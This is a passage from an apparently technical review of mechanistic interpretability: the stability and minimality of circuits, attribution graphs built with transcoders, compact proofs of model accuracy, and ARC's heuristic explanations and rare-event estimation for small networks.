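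Much of the difference between circuits comes from the search itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated each extraction with fresh prompts of the same kind. Two such circuits shared about 89% of their edges in Pythia-70m, but only about 56% in Pythia-1.4b. The circuits worked about equally well, so the network has many routes to the same answer, and the edges found in a single run are a more or less arbitrary choice among equivalent explanations. Keeping the edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

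A better scoring rule can reduce this instability. EAP-IG gives every step between the corrupted and clean inputs equal weight, even if an activation changes a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how much the activation changes in it. With 1,000 prompts per search, their circuits from repeated searches were at least as similar to each other as EAP-IG's, and about as faithful.

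Circuits for related tasks can also overlap so much that one of them works for both. Veloso and Schütze found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that recovered at least 80% of its performance on questions about gender. A circuit for guessing gender from stereotypes, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman, fully recovered the model's performance on sentences where a pronoun stated the gender. Adding up the sizes of separate circuits therefore overstates the number of edges needed to cover many tasks when their circuits share edges.

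### Circuits for a single prompt

A circuit that explains only one answer could be smaller than one that explains a whole task. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for such circuits in the original network, unlike attribution graphs, which also explain single prompts but use latents as nodes. For multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits with 1.3% of the 386,713 edges (about 5,000) recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average.

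These circuits were hard to find. On astronomy questions, ordinary EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges before it did better than choosing edges at random. Averaging scores over many prompts cancels much of the noise in the gradients, but this isn't possible with a single prompt. Wu and Barez noticed that paraphrases of a question sometimes led to a good circuit when the question itself did not, so they generated many candidate circuits and kept the best. Since 5,000 edges were enough, the figure of 100,000 reflected a poor search rather than the complexity of the computation. However, the best of many candidates may owe part of its score on a single question to luck.

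The usual formula for recovered performance is also unreliable for single prompts. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the corrupted input −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The formula divides by the small gap between the first two scores and gives about 215%. Wu and Barez instead measure how far this result is from 100%, subtract that distance from 100% and set negative scores to zero, so this circuit scores 0%. Wu and colleagues similarly attribute many of the extreme scores on individual prompts to small denominators rather than bad circuits.

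### Finding the smallest circuit

No practical method guarantees that a circuit is the smallest possible. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2025 that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard even for simple MLPs, and that several kinds of approximation are also intractable. These are worst-case results, and the smallest circuit may be easier to find in a trained network. But without an efficient method that always works, we cannot tell whether a 4,000-edge circuit is large because the network is complicated or because the search missed a smaller one.

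Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The network combines their outputs with ⊕, and the repeated terms cancel, so the result is always x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example in the toy network |
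|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | the first five components |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | the first three |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | the second and fourth |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller faithful circuit exists | the first alone |

The first three components pass a test that removes one component at a time, even though two of them are useless. Those two cancel each other, so they can only be removed together. Searches that delete edges one by one, such as ACDC, can get stuck in the same way.

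Stronger guarantees of minimality take more checks of faithfulness. For a graph with n parts, a method from Adolfi and colleagues finds a quasi-minimal circuit with about log n checks, while the method Hadad and colleagues use to find a locally minimal one can take about n². For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, the first method would need about 15 checks and the second could need about a billion.

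Hadad and colleagues also replace the usual check on sample inputs with a proof. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to check whether their outputs differ by at most δ for every input in a region. A second version of the proof covers every value that the ablated components could take for inputs in a region, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one replacement value. Circuits found by ordinary sampling often lacked this robustness, and even tiny changes to the input could make them disagree with the network.

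The experiments, published in February 2026, used image classifiers that are standard test cases for verification programs. No experiment used a language model, so the edge counts for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama have no such guarantee.

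## Attribution graphs for single prompts

Each attention head or MLP takes part in many unrelated tasks, so a circuit made of these components shows where a computation happens but not what each step is about. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) instead used sparse autoencoder latents as nodes, because people can often recognise what a latent responds to. In one application, a person marked latents as irrelevant to a classifier's task, and ablating them made the classifier generalise better.

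Sparse autoencoders leave out the MLPs' computations, so Marks and colleagues had to estimate each edge's strength from gradients. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoided these estimates in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing the MLPs. Their method produces attribution graphs, whose edges are exact within a modified copy of the model.

### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder has a long list of latents, like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

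a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the activations of the latents that read from it, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets a latent's score to zero if it is below a threshold. Training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active latents.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token on average, and an error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

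Swapping every MLP's output for the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's more often as the number of latents grew from 300,000 to 10 million, but the match rate reached only 50%. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up from layer to layer.

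### Matching the model on one prompt

A replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor global explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add an error node to each MLP output at each token, equal to the true output minus the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps.

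The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, even if the transcoder has no latents, so it is not evidence for the explanation.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the effect of one latent on another linear. The edge from latent s to latent t has strength

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

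where a_s is how strongly s is active and w_(s→t) is how much t's score rises for each unit of s, over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its score before the threshold. The graph's other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace their causes any further back.

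### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, then

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes. A node's influence v is its total effect on the output tokens according to B, weighted by their probabilities. The scores are

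replacement = Σ v(prompt tokens) / [Σ v(prompt tokens) + Σ v(error nodes)]

completeness = Σ v_t (1 − e_t) / Σ v_t

In the second formula, t runs over the latents and output tokens, e_t is the share of t's input that comes directly from error nodes, and v for an output token is its probability. This score is unrelated to circuit completeness.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from latent 2, latent 2 gets 70% of its input from latent 1, and latent 1 gets all of its input from a prompt token. Error nodes supply the rest. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The influences of the output, latent 2 and latent 1 are 1, 0.8 and 0.56, so the completeness score is (0.8 + 0.56 + 0.56) / 2.36 = 0.81. The replacement score is lower because it counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt.

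Long paths lower the replacement score, and cross-layer transcoders make paths shorter. On one prompt, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If each step kept a fraction of the influence equal to the completeness score, paths of these lengths would keep about 0.60 and 0.40 of it, so path length could account for most of the difference in replacement scores.

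Later transcoders for smaller models have higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open training library, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

### What a smaller graph costs

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by ranking the nodes by influence and keeping the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total influence, usually 80%. They then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. On long prompts, computing the full graph may be impractical. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential latents, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

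When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. The research model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG", and its graph had these sizes:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 42% |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 13% |

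These points lie close to a power law with an exponent of about 0.54, so halving the missing share takes about 3.6 times as many nodes. The power law comes from a single prompt, and it can't continue indefinitely because restoring nodes cannot remove the errors in the unpruned graph.

Training a transcoder with fewer active latents is another way to get a small graph. In a 2025 review of such work, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues from five organisations instead recommend training with 5 to 10 times as many active latents as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

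In an experiment from the same review, further training of transcoders for GPT-2 brought the replacement model's output closer to the original's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. A closer match in output therefore does not guarantee that more of the graph is traceable.

### A two-step question

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt has about ten tokens, so at an average of 235 active latents per token, about 2,350 would have been active. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of a graph's nodes.

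The researchers then grouped latents with related meanings by hand. In the resulting diagram, Dallas latents activate Texas latents. The Texas latents and latents that promote naming a capital together activate latents that promote "Austin". The diagram also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut as well as the two-step route.

To test this account, they changed the latents in the original model:

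| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas latents | Texas latents weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the latents for the word "capital" | latents for naming a capital weaken, but Texas latents hardly change |
| Suppress the latents for naming a capital | the model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas latents with California latents | the model answers "Sacramento" |

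Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the last test on Gemma 2 2B in *circuit-tracer*, using an open library that supports models of up to 14 billion parameters. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. They had to make a large change to get this result, multiplying the Texas latents by −4 and setting the California latents to 10 times their original strength.

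In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) found that Gemma's graph for almost the same prompt had 1,182 latents after pruning. Their program sorted 458 of these into eight groups by meaning, which gave a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. So 47% of the influence came from error nodes or from latents outside the groups. A hand-annotated version with 21 latents in five groups scored 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement.

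The much smaller version worked almost as well for controlling the model. Birardi and Paulo took questions about cities in the 49 other states and tried to change each answer to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with the program's groups and for 38 with the Texas and Austin latents from the hand-annotated graph. Random latents never worked, and the most influential latents, chosen regardless of meaning, worked for at most 6 states. A high influence score is therefore weak evidence that a latent determines the specific answer. Many influential latents may have a more general role, such as indicating that a place name comes next.

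The program's groups succeeded 73% of the time across all pairs of states, but only 19% of the time for questions about painters' first names. These rates are the best that Birardi and Paulo found after trying several combinations and strengths for each pair.

### When the replacement works differently

Interventions are a weaker test of a graph than they may seem. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention stays frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is almost certain to agree with the graph, because the graph's edges measure the same linear effect. An intervention therefore tests the graph mainly through its later effects, which could disagree with it.

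Ablating every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts showed a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one latent on another in the graph and the actual effect in the model. When the same small changes were made to the activations of the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Transcoders with more latents did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs better. Adding latents can therefore reduce reconstruction error without making the explanation more faithful to the mechanism.

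A cross-layer transcoder can also take shortcuts that the model does not. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders contained a seven-step chain through Copenhagen latents, along with Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into latents at the first layer that write directly to later layers. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it omits the reinforcement, which the model may use to build up its answer.

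In another example, Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit, using a latent that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which supports the idea of separate paths. But other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. According to the five-organisation review, attribution graphs show a collection of lookup rules instead because training a transcoder does not encourage it to preserve geometry. A rotation would be a much shorter description of addition than a separate rule for each combination of digits.

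### What the node count leaves out

A reader can understand a 21-node graph only with a description of what each latent does, and the cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million latents in 26 layers. Each latent needs one direction of 2,304 numbers for reading and an average of 13.5 such directions for writing to its own and later layers. Together, these directions contain about 84 billion numbers, roughly 32 times as many as the model has parameters.

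Such a list may not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that about 100 of the model's own MLP neurons are enough to control its behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did worse than both kinds of transcoder on all their measures, so the two studies disagree about how useful neurons are.

Some graphs are smaller because they explain only part of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that show only what changed when a base model became a reasoning model, and leaves the base model's own computation unexplained.

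The graph also omits inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. A graph of its answer to a question about Michael Jordan does not show the suppressed latents unless the researcher suspects they are relevant and adds them.

On unusual prompts, error nodes can leave nearly all of the model's computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, using scrambled capitals and misspellings in the request, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

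### Explaining attention

Because the graph takes attention patterns as given, it can miss the most important step. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that an earlier "Sally" led to the prediction. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to option B, but not how it had identified B as correct.

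*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. Attention between two tokens depends on pairs of latents, one at each token, so there is much more to describe. With 235 active latents at each token, up to about 55,000 pairs could contribute to a single head's attention from one to the other.

A team at Fudan University also replaces the attention layers with sparse units meant to be easier to interpret. Neuronpedia, a website where people can generate attribution graphs, now offers this method for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of latents that contribute most to determining which token each attention unit attends to.

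### Reading one graph and combining many

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with this method could easily miss a dangerous computation. They estimate that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At that rate, reading the graphs for 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

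One way to cover many prompts at once is to study the connections between latents directly. For latents s and t, the virtual weight V_st measures how strongly the directions that s writes match the direction that t reads, regardless of the prompt. But 10 million latents form about 50 trillion pairs, and many pairs have large weights even though the two latents are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two are active at the same time:

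V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over a large sample of text. This removes many meaningless connections, but also hides cases in which one latent consistently prevents another from becoming active. It also ignores effects that pass through attention.

The approach worked best on a narrow task. For the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Ameisen and colleagues mapped the connections among 2,931 latents in the research model and could interpret most of them. Specifying which latents these are, out of 10 million, takes about 38,600 bits, not counting their connections. A plain table of all 10,000 answers takes about 76,000 bits, and a short program for addition takes far fewer than either.

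Combining graphs is harder for ordinary language, because prompts with the same answer may involve different latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active for all of them. As with sparse autoencoders, the latents became more specific as the list of latents grew. Researchers can group similar latents by hand or with a program like Birardi and Paulo's, but Hanna and colleagues say it is still unknown how to combine graphs from many prompts into one coherent mechanism.

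## Proofs about a model and their length

A proof that a network is at least 95% accurate has to account for every possible input, whereas an attribution graph accounts for one prompt and the usual test of a circuit covers a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to measure how good an explanation is. They used their understanding of a small transformer to prove lower bounds on its accuracy, then scored each proof by its length and by how close its bound came to the true accuracy.

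Each proof consists of a general theorem and a calculation. The theorem guarantees that a program, given a network's parameters, returns a number no higher than the network's accuracy. The calculation is the record of running that program on one network. It is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

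The researcher's explanation determines which cases the program groups together and which parts of the network it simplifies. If the explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid, but b is low because the program assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that hurt accuracy most. Tests of circuits usually replace what is left out with an average or a value from another input instead.

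### Finding the largest of four numbers

The network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The head gives larger numbers higher attention scores. Each increase of 1 in the number adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention by 3.4, so 40 gets about 480 times as much attention as 35. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they get. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

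The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 10, 25, 40, 3, it checks simpler sequences such as 10, 10, 40, 3 and 25, 25, 40, 3. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the original. The proof works because attention takes a weighted average, so if neither 10s nor 25s alone cause an error, a mixture of them can't either. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, and the proof calculates the contribution of each part of the network once and reuses it.

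The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. If the third number is well below the largest, they do not check its exact value and assume the worst one. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, where v is the number of possible input values:

| Proof | Growth with v | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v⁵ | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
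| Cubic | v³ | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v² | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, terms minimised separately | v² | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Rank-one attention scores | v² | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Rank-one attention scores, cruder error bound | v² | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the values one would still have to measure to fully know the network's behaviour, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 2²⁴ sequences.

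The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers accuracy by a further 25 points.

### Where a shorter proof loses accuracy

Some of the loss comes from treating related quantities as if they were independent. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of a sum. One term is 0 for small inputs and 10 for large ones, and the other is the reverse, so the sum is always 10. A proof that minimises each term separately gets 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one term into the other before minimising. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length.

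Approximating a matrix causes another loss. The attention scores form a 64-by-64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it can attend to. The rows are nearly identical because larger numbers get higher scores whatever the last number is, so a rank-one approximation replaces the 4,096 entries with a column of 64 numbers multiplied by a row of 64 numbers. This rank-one component has a singular value, a measure of its size, of about 7,800, compared with 13 for the next largest component.

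The remainder is tiny by comparison, but the proof has to cover the worst case, in which the remainder always pushes toward the wrong answer. If the only known limit on the remainder is its largest singular value, 13, it could shift one number's score relative to another's by up to 13 × √2 / √32 ≈ 3.3 (the network divides its scores by √32). Without the remainder, the scores of two numbers that are two apart differ by only about 2.5, so the proof can't rule out that the network attends more to 38 than to 40. A better bound on how much the entries in a row can differ raised the guarantee from 28.4% to 67.5%.

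At this size, the rank-one proof is no shorter than the basic sub-cubic one, because it still multiplies out the other matrices. When Gross and colleagues also approximated the direct path and used the cruder error bound for both, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

### Understanding, faithfulness and length

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. This is partly built into the measures, because a proof that leaves more unexplained usually has more cases to check. But Gross and colleagues also could not shorten the part of the proof about how the head copies numbers, a mechanism they did not fully understand. They also learned from short proofs that the direct path must do nearly the same thing whatever the last number is, because replacing every row of its table with the average row hardly changed the guarantee.

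Their other main finding is that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds at the same length. Proofs that relied on the rank-one approximation guaranteed higher accuracy for those of the 151 networks that the approximation fit better. In the clearest case, the guarantee rose by about two percentage points for every increase of 100 in the ratio between the two largest singular values. This ratio averaged about 620 and accounted for 41% of the variation between networks, so the evidence is moderate, and it concerns one approximation in one kind of network.

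### The record of running the network

The earlier sections compare an explanation's length with the size of the parameter file, which may be the wrong baseline. One of the researchers behind the compact proofs has argued that the length should instead be compared with the record of running the network on every input or, for a language model, on every text in its training data. The parameters are like a program's source code. Someone who has them still has to run the network to find out what it does, and an explanation is useful to the extent that it makes this unnecessary.

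For the four-number network, the sub-cubic proof needs about 67 million times fewer operations than brute force. Measured against the network's parameter count, it seems to compress nothing, because it leaves roughly as many numbers unexplained, about 2¹³. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, proof length also counts running time, so a proof that started from the network's training code would have to include the whole training run.

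However, an explanation can easily be shorter than the record of a model's computation and still be far too long for a person to read. Running a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations. An explanation a trillion times shorter would still have 16 billion steps, twice as many as the model has parameters.

### Modular addition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to test explanations of mechanisms found by any other method. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to networks that learn operations such as combining rotations or permutations.

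The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP, although MLPs contain most of a typical language model's parameters. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the MLP of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around to 0 at 59, so 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

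The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. Averaging the representations of a and b gives half the angle of their sum, and the MLP has to double it. Yip and colleagues found that it does this by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

Here k sets how fast the angle turns as a number increases, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each of the 512 neurons has its own angle φ and computes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve. The output layer adds these areas.

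Running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs of inputs requires computing about 1.8 million neuron values. With the integral, one pass over the 512 neurons bounds the error for every pair. For the four values of k that the main network used, this bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is 11 to 16 times the actual error because it assumes that the curve is at its steepest everywhere and does not account for errors cancelling each other. It also covers only the MLP's main calculation, so it does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

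Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and calculated bounds for the 100 in which every neuron used the same k for input and output. Counting each k in each network as one case, all the actual errors were below 10% in 82% of cases. The median bound on the integration error in these cases was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a simpler bound that did not use the integral.

The integral predicts weak output scores for some pairs of inputs, but the network's actual scores were stronger. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a smaller, previously unknown signal in the same neurons, which turns twice as fast as the main signal and is strongest where the main signal is weak.

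### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues see the build-up of small, unstructured errors as a major obstacle to short proofs. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. When they approximated each matrix separately with a rank-one matrix, the individual errors were small. But to bound the total error, they had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee useless.

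A simplified calculation shows why depth could make this worse. Suppose that each step of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, and that the explanation of each matrix is off by 10%:

| Steps | Total error in the worst case | Typical total error if the errors are random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 20% |
| 40 | 4,400% | 70% |

The worst-case error is 1.1 raised to the number of steps, minus 1. Random errors partly cancel, so they grow much more slowly. But a proof can use this only if it shows that the errors cancel, and the simplest way to show that is to multiply out the matrices, which the approximation was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network do not build up. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

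### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, takes this route. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although almost everyone expects it.

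A heuristic explanation gives a best guess, assuming no structure except what someone has pointed out. For example, if the digits of π are treated as random, the best guess is that a tenth of them are zeros. That estimate can change if someone finds a pattern. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the four-number network. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were, because he approximated the error terms instead of assuming the worst case.

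Without a proof, there is no guarantee to score. ARC instead measures a heuristic explanation by how surprising the network's behaviour is once one has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the choices in the network that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour would be by chance, given the explanation. They correspond to proof length and looseness of the bound, but both are in bits, so one can add them.

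ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A brute-force proof also has 256 cases.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
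|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, wherever one half has AND, the other has OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Together, the patterns mean that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so the last gate computes "X or not X", which is always true. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and by itself saves only slightly more than that, so someone who accepted only clear improvements would have stopped before finding the full explanation.

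This resembles the minimum description length principle, but the two methods explain different things. "Always TRUE" describes the 256 outputs in very few bits but does not explain why this circuit produces them. The count also depends on which alternatives one considers possible, as with any code. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit because ARC assumes that each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. If it could be any of the 16 gates with two inputs, noticing it would take four bits.

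### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Surprise accounting can also define full understanding. In ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), an explanation is complete when its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The paper applies this standard to tiny recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000 cases. Its decision depends on a weighted difference between the two inputs, with different weights in each of six regions. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters takes 14 bits. Checking which weight is larger takes 4 bits for four of the regions, and checking that the weights are nearly equal takes 22 bits for the other two. The total is 40 bits, compared with 320 for the parameters at 32 bits each. The researchers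 think training probably had to select the network with about this much precision, so they consider it fully understood.

Going through the regions one by one does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed the size of the parameter file. The researchers believe they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, after using its approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

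The researchers could not turn what they knew about a 432-parameter network into a good estimate of its accuracy, which is 95.3%. The network reads ten numbers, and they worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one. They used the idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand. But most of the other neurons have dense connections, and the approximation errors grew as the researchers analyzed more complicated neurons.

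### Estimating behaviour without sampling

ARC has since focused on a more practical goal than full understanding. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has an explanation that makes it possible to estimate this equally well, with the same amount of computing, by reasoning from the network's structure. The explanation must also help answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise it could just state the one answer required.

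Such estimates could be far better than sampling for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability, 10⁻¹⁸, by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

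The conjecture allows an explanation to be as long as the network, and ARC expects that people may find it just as hard to understand. An algorithm would read the explanation and produce the estimate.

By the end of 2025, ARC had algorithms that could compete with sampling on several problems with random structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for MLPs with random parameters. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It describes the activations by their averages, the correlations between pairs, and, for more accuracy, quantities that involve three or four neurons at a time. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, about 33,000 quantities for pairs and 2.8 million for triples.

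Each further level therefore multiplies the size of the description by about a hundred. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, apart from constants, each level also multiplies the squared error by the number of hidden layers divided by the width. This factor is 1/64 for four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1/32 for eight, so extra detail helps less in deeper networks. In experiments at this width, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

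Wu and colleagues also estimated the probabilities of rare outputs in networks with four hidden layers. For an event with a probability of one in 570,000, their method's error was below 30%. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 random samples, which are too few to estimate such a small probability well.

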